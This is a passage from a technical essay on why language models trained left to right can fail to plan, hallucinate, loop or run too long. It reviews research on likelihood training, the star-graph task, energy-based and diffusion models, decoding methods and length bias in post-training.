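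Theorists measure this kind of failure by dividing the learned model's error by the error of the best model in its class. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that with likelihood training this ratio can grow in proportion to H, even if every candidate model assigns reasonable probabilities. If some candidates assign almost no probability to texts that do occur, the ratio can be infinite. In that case, a modified loss reduces it to roughly order H.

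Further changes to the loss can't beat that in the worst case, as long as the loss is a sum of separate terms for each token. Jiang and colleagues say the barrier applies to every learner that builds its model one position at a time.

With unlimited computation, however, the ratio can stay below a constant, however long the texts are. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with an existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator, which compares candidate models in pairs. For two candidates q₁ and q₂ and a training text x, the comparison can use the score

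(√q₁(x) − √q₂(x)) / (√q₁(x) + √q₂(x))

This always lies between −1 and 1, so a single strange text can't outweigh many ordinary ones. But the method must find the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for a large class of models.

Jiang and colleagues designed an efficient algorithm that keeps part of this advantage. It gives less weight to the few texts that would pull the parameters away from a good fit, and achieves a ratio of order √H. Ignoring constants, the ratio would be 100 for texts of 10,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for likelihood training. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can do better for models with any number of parameters, if it must return a model from the original class. The proof assumes, as is standard in complexity theory, that fast randomized algorithms can't solve all problems in NP.

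The learner with a constant ratio chooses from the same left-to-right models as likelihood training does, so a good autoregressive model was available and the log loss led to a worse one. In these examples, then, the objective is at fault. It is less clear how much the objective matters for real language models, because the theorems describe worst cases. Jiang and colleagues' result also applies only to a vocabulary of two tokens and to linear models, whose features are fixed in advance, whereas a transformer learns its own. It is still unknown whether an efficient learner could beat √H by returning something outside the class.

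There is also some practical evidence that the objective matters. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on programming questions. They fed the model's own answers and reference answers into a frozen copy of the original model and measured how far apart its internal activations were on average. After ordinary likelihood training, this gap grew steadily with answer length.

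They then trained the model to reduce this gap directly. For each prompt, the model wrote several continuations of eight tokens. The reward was higher if they resembled the reference and lower if they were too similar to each other. The resulting model had the smallest gap at every length tested, including lengths far beyond eight tokens. It also solved more programming problems and had a lower log loss on new text than the model with likelihood training. Reinforcement learning on whether the code ran correctly raised accuracy by a similar amount but increased both the gap and the log loss. All of these models wrote from left to right, and the gains held for models of up to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

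*SequenceMatch*, an earlier method, also replaced the likelihood objective and gave the model a backspace action to delete a token that had taken the text off course. It improved on likelihood training in text generation and arithmetic.

### A choice that teacher forcing doesn't teach

The argument that errors compound depends on the assumption that the model has learned to predict the next token well. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple task in which the model fails to learn this during training.

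The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead out from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names a goal at the end of one path. The model must write out the path from the centre to the goal. For example, if the paths are 7 → 31 → 52 → 88 and 7 → 64 → 15 → 40, and the goal is 40, the correct answer is 7, 64, 15, 40. The only hard choice is the first step, from 7 to either 31 or 64. Working backwards from 40 makes this choice easy, because only one connection leads into each node.

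Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each later one. Given 64, it can find 15 by looking up the connection that starts at 64, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. The model quickly learns this lookup, which is enough to predict every node except the first. After that, it has only the first node left to learn. To predict that node, it has to chain together several backward lookups. If any one of them is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so training doesn't reward a partly correct method.

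Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 examples until they reproduced all the training answers. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is one time in five on a graph with five paths. GPT-2 Large, pretrained on text, failed in the same way as smaller models trained from scratch, and so did Mamba, which is not a transformer. To confirm the explanation, the researchers put a random first node into the answer and let the models continue. In almost every setting, the models followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

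A program that checks answers and backtracks would be little help here, because the model has never learned which first step is better. The problem is different when a model has learned the right path but makes a mistake while writing it out.

Two changes to the training at least partly fixed the problem. When the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, even those trained from scratch learned the task under ordinary teacher forcing. The other change kept the original order but replaced the revealed answer with meaningless placeholder tokens, so the lookup no longer worked. This "teacherless" training solved some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the models couldn't even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), which re-examined the experiment, also reports that the teacherless method didn't work consistently.

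The failure therefore requires both a left-to-right order that puts the hard choice first and teacher forcing, which reveals the correct answer so far during training. The model also fails to learn a solution that exists, since the chain rule guarantees that some next-token predictor can do the task. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) argues on similar grounds that the objective itself isn't short-sighted. On new graphs with five paths, guessing the first node gives a loss of ln 5, or about 1.6, while the correct method gives a loss of zero, so a model that looks ahead achieves the lowest possible loss. The difficulty is reaching that model by gradually adjusting the parameters.

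A model could get around the problem by first writing the path backwards as working, then copying it out in the right order. The star-graph answers leave out these intermediate steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan say their result is compatible with earlier proofs that models can learn otherwise unlearnable tasks if the training text includes such steps.

They suspect that the same thing happens with stories. A novel may open with a conflict, reveal a backstory that explains it, and then use the backstory to resolve it. The author has to think of the backstory first. A model could learn to write plausible resolutions from the text so far without learning to choose an opening with the backstory in mind, and would then produce arbitrary conflicts with contrived endings. They concede that this conjecture would be hard to test.

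### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic published evidence in 2025 that a next-token predictor can plan ahead in ordinary text. Its researchers looked at the internal activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Activations representing the word "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed those activations, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though that spoiled the rhyme.

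The model still produced its tokens from left to right, but its choice of early words depended on a word it would write only at the end of the line. The star-graph models failed to learn to make early choices depend on later ones.

The difference may come from the training data. Many words in the second line of a couplet lead up to the rhyme, so even a vague idea of the final word helps the model predict them, whereas a partial plan doesn't help it predict anything in the star graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether likelihood training alone taught it to plan.

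### Energy-based models

An energy-based model gives each complete text a single score, called its energy. LeCun, who co-wrote a 2006 tutorial on such models, has long favoured this approach. Because the model scores the whole text at once, it doesn't have to fix the opening before taking the ending into account. By convention, better texts have lower energy, but it is simpler to use a weight that is higher for better texts. The probability of a text is its weight divided by the total weight of all possible texts.

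That total is hard to compute. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares the computation needed to write ten tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000. An autoregressive model computes 100,000 scores at each step, or a million in all. An energy-based model would have to add up the weights of all 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts. In practice, researchers use sampling methods that improve a text through many small random changes, but these are slow and only approximate.

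Blondel and colleagues proved that the two kinds of model can represent the same distributions. Suppose an energy-based model allows only four texts and gives them these weights: "red wine" 9, "red milk" 1, "cold wine" 4 and "cold milk" 6. The total is 20, so "red wine" has probability 9/20, or 0.45. An autoregressive model can get the same result by giving "red" a probability of 10/20 and then "wine" a probability of 9/10. To do so, its probability for "red" must already take into account everything that could follow. In general, the autoregressive model's logit for a token is

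logit = immediate score of the token + log(total weight of all continuations)

Converting an autoregressive model into an energy-based one takes little computation. The reverse conversion takes computation that grows exponentially with the length of the text, because every step requires summing the weights of all possible continuations. But Blondel and colleagues also showed that training on example texts doesn't require this conversion. If the network can represent any function and training reaches the lowest possible loss, teacher forcing produces the same distribution as training an energy-based model would. In experiments on tiny artificial languages, both models reached the same loss and improved at nearly the same rate.

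Real networks don't meet these conditions. An autoregressive network has to estimate the value of every possible future from the text so far, while an energy-based network takes the finished text as input. Blondel and colleagues don't establish how much harder the autoregressive network's task is. They also prove that if its logits are off by at most ε, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most 2Tε for texts of up to T tokens, so the guarantee weakens as texts get longer.

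The same paper connects energy-based models with post-training, in which developers often use reinforcement learning to increase a reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal result, each answer's probability is its original probability times the exponential of its reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. This is an energy-based model. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 1.1 higher, it ends up about three times as likely as the other. Developers train an autoregressive model to approximate this ideal, so most assistants already learn from scores for whole answers, even though they write one token at a time.

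Explicitly energy-based language models are still at an early stage. *NRGPT* (2026) modifies the GPT design so that the network's computation becomes a search for low energy, and reports good results on Shakespeare's text and on ListOps, a set of nested list calculations. Neither these tests nor Blondel and colleagues' experiments include a direct comparison of factual error, repetition or planning in models as large as today's assistants.

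### Diffusion language models

Diffusion models are a more developed alternative. The usual kind is masked diffusion. During training, the software replaces a random share of the tokens in a text with masks, and the network predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, the software starts with a row of masks and repeatedly fills in the positions where the network is most confident, until no masks are left. It can fill several positions in one step, which makes these models fast.

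Diffusion models change the order but keep a similar objective. Their training loss adds up the log losses for the hidden tokens. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that this loss amounts to the average log loss of a model that writes tokens one at a time in random order. Diffusion models therefore have no obvious protection against the failure in Jiang and colleagues' example, where the order made no difference.

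Diffusion models also need more training computation than autoregressive models to reach the same likelihood. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models and found that a masked diffusion model needed 12.8 times as much. The figure was 17.8 under an older scoring method, which assumed a random order that diffusion models don't use in practice. The gap narrowed when the model wrote blocks from left to right and used diffusion only within each block. It was 9.6 times with blocks of 32 tokens, 5.9 with eight and 4.1 with four. A more efficient architecture reduced the last figure to 3.0. Nearly all large diffusion models now work in blocks, so they have kept part of the left-to-right order.

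*Block Diffusion* (2025) found a similar pattern using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. After training on 65 billion tokens, an autoregressive model had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with at most 31.8 for masked diffusion and at most 28.2 for diffusion in blocks of four tokens. By this measure, left to right seems to be a good order for learning text.

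Diffusion models can do better than autoregressive ones when training text is scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found this using the same network and data for both methods, varying only the order in which the model predicted tokens. A likely reason is that diffusion training hides different tokens each time it reuses a text, so the model gets a new exercise from the same material.

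Diffusion models have improved quickly. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, showed that a diffusion model trained from scratch could follow instructions and learn from examples in its prompt. Developers then converted existing autoregressive models into diffusion models. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports that converted models of up to 100 billion parameters are competitive with their autoregressive counterparts. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that was again trained from scratch. This model came within 2.5 points of Qwen3, an autoregressive model, on tests of olympiad problems and coding, but was further behind on Chinese-language knowledge tests.

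Speed is now the main selling point of diffusion language models. Google's DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256 tokens and produces about 1,500 tokens per second on a single H100 chip, according to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026). Google made it by fine-tuning Gemma 4, and it can still write from left to right with only a small loss of quality. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the company's Mercury 3, released in October 2026, outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times faster. Those two competitors are the fast, cheap models in their families, and both OpenAI and Anthropic offer stronger ones.

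### Does another order reduce the faults?

If the left-to-right order caused hallucination, diffusion models should hallucinate less. Guo and Tan (2026) tested this in *Lost in Diffusion* with two pairs of base models. They compared the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, which has a similar size and architecture but different training data. They also compared the diffusion model Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. This pair is a closer match because Dream-7B's developers started from Qwen2.5-7B's weights, so both models began with the same knowledge.

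| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B (left to right) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B (left to right) | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions answered correctly | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Attempted short answers that were wrong | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Precision of claims in long answers | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Failure to reject questions about invented things | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

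The diffusion models did worse on every measure in the table. All four models did poorly on these tasks, partly because they were small and had no post-training. The diffusion models also had to fill in up to 1,024 tokens at once, more than their training had prepared them for, so the gap could be smaller in everyday use. Even so, changing the order didn't eliminate hallucination. There was little reason to expect it to, because the lower bound on falsehoods in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) doesn't depend on next-word prediction.

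Guo and Tan also found faults that left-to-right models don't have. They examined 200 hallucinated outputs from the diffusion models by hand. In 58% of Dream's examined outputs and 38% of LLaDA's, the model had placed a stray number or a piece of code late in the text and then filled the space before it with an unrelated maths lesson or programming tutorial. In other outputs, the text broke down into empty symbols or stopped abruptly because two separately written parts didn't fit together.

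Evidence on repetition is thinner. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one small model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories and generated 1,000 samples. Almost all (99.8%) of the autoregressive model's stories began with the same word, while 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories had a unique five-word opening, though some contained grammatical mistakes. These figures measure how much the stories resemble one another, but a model could open every story differently and still get stuck in a loop halfway through, so the experiment can't show whether diffusion prevents looping.

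Diffusion models plausibly have an advantage in planning. In the star-graph task, a diffusion model could in principle fill in the node next to the goal first and work backwards. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier studies that found advantages in long-range planning and in reversal, such as recalling a fact in the opposite direction from the training text. Guo and Tan are more cautious about reversal. They argue that seeing both sides of a gap may help a model detect an inconsistency, but that the models they tested had no way to correct it.

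Those models could fill in a masked position but couldn't change it afterwards, so they had to fit the rest of the text around any early mistake, much as a left-to-right model continues from its own errors. Raising the number of steps from 128 to 1,024 made Dream's long answers more accurate but didn't change the accuracy of LLaDA's. Guo and Tan found that LLaDA had mostly been filling in its text from left to right anyway. Newer diffusion models, such as LLaDA2.1, can edit tokens they have already written, but the comparison didn't include them.

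## Why outputs loop and run too long

A language model can ramble by getting stuck in a loop, repeating a phrase or argument until it reaches the length limit, or by writing varied, fluent text that is much longer than the task needs. Loops come mainly from errors in the model's probabilities, and greedy decoding and low temperatures make looping worse. Excess length often comes from post-training, which can reward long answers or penalize them too lightly.

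### The most probable text

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) measured how often GPT-2 Large loops under different decoding rules. The model wrote 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens from the openings of web pages. A continuation counted as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Source of the text | Repetitive texts | Perplexity |
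|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 texts in parallel | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Top-k (k = 40) at temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |

Measured by perplexity, GPT-2's own greedy text was almost completely predictable to the model, and human text was much less so. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this difference is a property of language, because people avoid stating the obvious and so rarely choose the most predictable word many times in a row. Text from plain sampling looped as rarely as human text but was often incoherent. Nucleus sampling came close to human text on both measures.

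Wider beam searches looped less, largely because their outputs were shorter. Given a news story about unicorns in the Andes, a search over 32 parallel texts kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, while a search over 64 stopped without producing any text.

Beam search only approximates the most probable text. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2024), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used an exact search instead. For 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, the most probable output of the base model LLaMA-7B was empty. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%.

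They argue that even a perfect model can have this flaw. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and that a small fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead, such as a blank page. A perfect model gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad text a probability of ε/10, so a bad text is the most probable output if ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion were bad, sampling would produce a bad text once in a trillion attempts, but an exact search for the most probable text would return one every time. For a sentence with only 20 good translations, ε would have to exceed one third before a bad text became the most probable output. The experiments fit this pattern. When LLaMA's most probable output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer.

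This weakens Gao's argument that a perfect model would not loop because people hardly ever write endless repetition. A repetitive text with a low probability can still be the most probable text if every good text has an even lower probability. But this reasoning does not explain loops in greedy decoding, which gets stuck only if the model gives the repeated token a higher probability than any other token at each step.

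### Unlikelihood training

In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) blamed the likelihood objective for repetition. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and found that, even when it was continuing human text, 62% of its top predictions were words that had appeared in the previous 128 words, compared with 49% of the words people wrote.

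Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L = − log p(xₜ) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c))

Here xₜ is the true next token, and the sum runs over every token c that already appears in the context, except xₜ. All probabilities are conditional on the text so far. With α = 1, a wrong repeat with probability 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with probability 0.1 adds only 0.1.

This version still uses teacher forcing, so Welleck and colleagues added a short second stage in which the model wrote its own continuations and the loss penalized tokens in repeated sequences.

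| Training | Repeated four-word sequences under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% |
| Penalty on human text | 28.3% |
| Penalty on the model's own text | 13.7% |
| Both penalties | 5.8% |
| (Human text) | 0.6% |

Training on the model's own text helped more than training on human text, which suggests that exposure bias contributed to the looping. With both penalties, perplexity rose only slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the original's in 82% of comparisons when both models used beam search. When the original model used nucleus sampling, they preferred the new model's text in 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant.

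This remedy's success does not prove that the likelihood objective caused the looping. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that looping correlates strongly with the amount of repetition in the training data. They also greatly reduced looping by keeping the model from attending to some of the repeated words during training. In their view, unlikelihood training and several other remedies all work by penalizing repetition in the training data. If they are right, a looping model is partly reproducing patterns in its data, as likelihood training is designed to make it do.

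### Why a loop is hard to leave

Holtzman and colleagues noticed that each time GPT-2 repeated a phrase, the probability of another repetition rose. This happened with nearly every phrase they tried, including random ones. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) works out what this means for escaping a loop.

Suppose a model is repeating a five-token phrase and gives each token a probability of 95%. Under plain sampling, it completes another copy with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so on average it writes between three and four more copies before it breaks off. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, each repeated token passes the threshold on its own, so the software discards all the alternatives and the loop can't end unless the model's probabilities change. Lowering the temperature makes this more likely. With a temperature of 0.7 applied before nucleus sampling, a token needs a probability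 of only 82.3% to shut out all the others.

Chen and Wang tested this on 11 open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by feeding them a sentence or line repeated up to 200 times. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, the models could not break out of between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages during the last ten repetitions. With plain sampling, they could break out of all of them. So although nucleus sampling makes loops less likely to start than greedy decoding does, it can make an established loop permanent.

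Many programs for running open models offer a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens the model has already used. A penalty with a fixed maximum makes loops less likely but doesn't rule them out. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, subtracting 3 from the repeated token's logit means the loop locks when the token's probability before the penalty reaches 99.45% instead of 90%, and some models reach that level after enough repetitions. A penalty that keeps growing eventually breaks any loop.

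One popular penalty, DRY, grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage, but it restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk to protect formatting. These characters are common in JSON and other structured output, where loops are also more frequent. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured outputs and never in prose, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of structured outputs and 7% of prose. All 199 loops that survived DRY in Chen and Wang's tests had at most seven tokens between these characters.

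DRY also reduced accuracy on two sets of maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, probably because calculations have to repeat expressions. Chen and Wang propose a penalty that increases with the number of times the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens. With this penalty alone, only one of 1,800 structured outputs ran to the length limit, and maths accuracy was no lower than with the default settings. However, the models produced fewer new items in long lists.

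### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved, but it returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They counted a response as a loop if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. A looser threshold of ten tokens repeated ten times mostly added harmless cases in which a model had reused a formula.

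At temperature zero, every model looped, and smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small student model trained on text from the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause. Both models write from left to right, so the order alone can't explain the gap.

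Difficult problems also led to more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Phi-4-reasoning was an exception because it often found and presented the answer, then got stuck announcing that it would produce the answer in plain text. A version of this model with a small amount of additional reinforcement learning looped about as often (45% against 43%), so that training did not solve the problem.

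Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One starts from a choice between a step that is hard to learn and a step that is easy. Suppose a model can either take the next step of a proof or restate a known fact. In the teacher's text, the correct next step follows 70% of the time and the restatement 30%. There are five possible next steps, each correct in a fifth of the contexts, but the student can't tell these contexts apart. It has to use the same probabilities in all of them, and likelihood training sets these to the average frequencies:

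- restating the fact: p = 0.30
- each of the five next steps: (1 − p)/n = 0.70/5 = 0.14

Greedy decoding always moves forward with the teacher's probabilities, but with the student's it restates the fact, returns to the same choice and restates the fact again. This happens whenever (1 − p)/n is less than p, where p is the probability of restating the fact and n is the number of forward steps the student can't tell apart. For p = 0.3, three such steps are enough. The student still correctly assigns a total probability of 70% to moving forward, but it splits this among five steps, so each gets only 14%. Greedy decoding picks the most likely single option, which is the restatement at 30%.

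OpenThinker3-1.5B showed a similar pattern on a problem about arranging twelve letters into alphabetized pairs. It counted the pairings correctly, then repeatedly explained that each pair is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off where the final loop began and had the student and its teacher each continue from there 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained an idea that helped solve the problem, and one of the student's did.

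### What a higher temperature does

Providers of reasoning models commonly recommend a fairly high temperature to prevent loops. The table shows how temperature affects the student in the example and a teacher that has learned the correct step. The fourth column gives the average number of attempts the student needs to take the correct step, if every other step leads back to the same choice.

| Temperature | Student restates the fact | Student takes the correct step | Average number of choices needed | Teacher takes the correct step |
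|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | never succeeds | 100% |
| 0.5 | 47.9% | 10.4% | 9.6 | 84.5% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 14.0% | 7.1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 22.6% | 15.5% | 6.5 | 60.4% |

Raising the temperature ends the permanent loop, because the student sometimes picks one of the five next steps. But temperature changes all five equally, so the correct one remains no more likely than the other four. Even at an extremely high temperature, where all six options are about equally likely, the student would take the correct step only about one time in six. The response no longer looks like a loop, but it is still much longer than necessary.

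Pipis and colleagues confirmed this with small transformers trained on the star-graph task. They added a start node before the central node and trained the models on walks that sometimes returned to it, much as a reasoning model restarts an argument. Returning to the start was easier than choosing among the five paths. With greedy decoding, the models often moved back and forth between the start and the centre, and they reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, whereas guessing a path would have succeeded 20% of the time.

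When the training walks also explored some wrong paths, the model did much better at higher temperatures. Even so, at temperature 1 it needed 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal within the length limit about 72% of the time, while a perfect learner almost always would have. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Pipis and colleagues fixed a bug and retrained the models.

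The other mechanism requires no hard step. Here the training walks chose among the five paths at random, so each should have had a probability of 20%. The trained model gave some paths slightly more and others slightly less, and it tended to favour the same paths each time it returned to the centre. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a loop. In an average response, the model went down its favourite path almost 12 times, and it reached the goal only 44% of the time.

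Self-conditioning, in which a model continues patterns in its own earlier output, can't be the only explanation. The model's second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never selected it and so never added it to the text.

In this case, a higher temperature fixed the problem. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and responses were as short as those of a perfect learner. Changing the training data also worked. When the training walks were slightly biased towards paths not yet taken, greedy decoding stopped looping and always reached the goal. How much a higher temperature helps therefore depends on the size of the errors in the model's probabilities.

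Pipis and colleagues also found a possible reason why repetition makes further repetition more likely. They replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that looped between the start and the centre. This hardly affected the model's first few steps, but once the model had looped several times, the probability that it would loop again rose towards 100%. This is probably because text that has already repeated itself many times resembles the rare looping examples more than the normal ones.

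### Circular arguments

A model can also loop without repeating itself word for word. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems meant to provoke loops, including long divisions, square roots, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat.

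| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, while statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. The two closed models, both from 2025, rarely looped even on these problems and never looped on AIME 2025.

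Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The type of loop may partly explain the difference. In Duan and colleagues' results, statement loops became rarer as models grew in both the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 families, but numerical loops showed no such trend. A contest problem written in words probably gives a model more chances to repeat statements than to repeat digits. The two groups also used different decoding settings, and Pipis and colleagues compared loop rates at temperature zero.

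Statement loops usually began when a model could not solve a problem but kept writing. It started more and more sentences with words such as "But" and "Wait", and restated the same argument in different words before repeating itself exactly. Its attention was concentrated on the very beginning of the text and the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens were repetitive, they reinforced the repetition.

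Software can sometimes detect a loop early because the circular argument starts before the exact repetition. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations and raised an alarm when its scores stayed high for several sentences. Depending on the model, this caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the exact repetition began. But it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses, which would be cut off if a program stopped at every alarm.

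*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured the share of failed attempts on AIME 2025 that kept returning to a line of reasoning the model had already rejected. Switching from greedy decoding to nucleus sampling reduced this share from 83% to 48% for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 52% to 38% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Training on written reasoning can cause loops even when the task is not mathematical. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) trained three models to review stories against 14 criteria. The models almost always finished when the training examples contained only scores and reviews, but often failed to reach the final report when the examples also included a reviewer's reasoning. Of 4,007 failures, 88.6% contained a loop. About 96% of these loops occurred under three criteria that required the model to list things, and narrative pacing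 was the riskiest.

Exact repetition accounts for only a small share of futile reasoning on very hard tasks. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) sorted futile reasoning into three groups. Plausible derivations with hidden errors made up 57% to 68%, and an endless series of new attempts made up 30% to 40%. Exact repetition fell from 13% on the easiest tasks to 2% on the hardest. This is consistent with the finding that hard problems cause more loops, because Pipis and colleagues measured loops as a share of all responses, whereas these figures are shares of the futile ones.

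A program that blocks repeated text will miss most of the wasted text. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) edited models internally to suppress repetition. In models with 26 and 31 billion parameters, this mostly replaced exact repetition with endless self-correction on hard factual questions, because suppressing repetition could not supply a fact the model lacked. One model spent thousands of tokens trying to recall the title of a television episode and at one point wrote "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly".

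### How training rewards long answers

Answers can also run too long without looping. Many developers train assistants with a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they would prefer. If people tend to choose longer answers, the reward model learns to score answers higher just for being longer.

Raters' mild preference for longer answers can become a strong preference in the model. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A standard reward model represents this as a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning raises an answer's probability exponentially with its reward. In the ideal case, giving the reward a weight of ten would therefore make the longer answer 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as the shorter one, so the model would choose it 98% of the time.

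Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that, in the setups they studied, longer answers accounted for most of the increase in reward during training. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that the full reward model had brought over fine-tuning on example answers.

Reasoning models can learn to write at length in another way, even when a program checks their answers and no human preferences are involved. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced this to a detail of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO then gives every answer an "advantage", which compares its reward with those of the others:

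A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of four answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other two get 0. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. GRPO then divides each advantage by the answer's length and applies the result to every token in that answer. A wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.01 per token, while a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets only −0.001 per token.

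The same division favours short answers when they are correct, because each token of a correct 100-token answer gets ten times as much reward as each token of a 1,000-token one. The bias towards length therefore appears mainly on questions that the model gets wrong. Training still makes a long wrong answer less likely, but it penalises each token less than in a short wrong answer, so the model's wrong answers gradually get longer.

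DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that the training formula may have caused some of this growth. They also found phrases such as "Wait" and "Aha" in the base model's answers before any reinforcement learning, and found that more reflection in R1-Zero did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

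Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, no longer divides by length or by the standard deviation. In their experiments, wrong answers stopped getting longer and the model reasoned as well as before. Several open-source implementations of PPO, an older method, also divided by length, although its published formula does not. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers kept the division out of habit from pretraining, where it does no harm because all training sequences have the same length.

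*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reached the same conclusion by comparing training on correct answers only with training on both correct and wrong answers. Including the wrong ones made outputs longer. The effect can be small, however. *R²PO* (2026) compared the answers of a baseline model and a GRPO-trained model to 100 school-level maths questions. Wrong answers averaged 281 tokens for the baseline and 295 for the GRPO-trained model, while correct ones averaged 212 for both.

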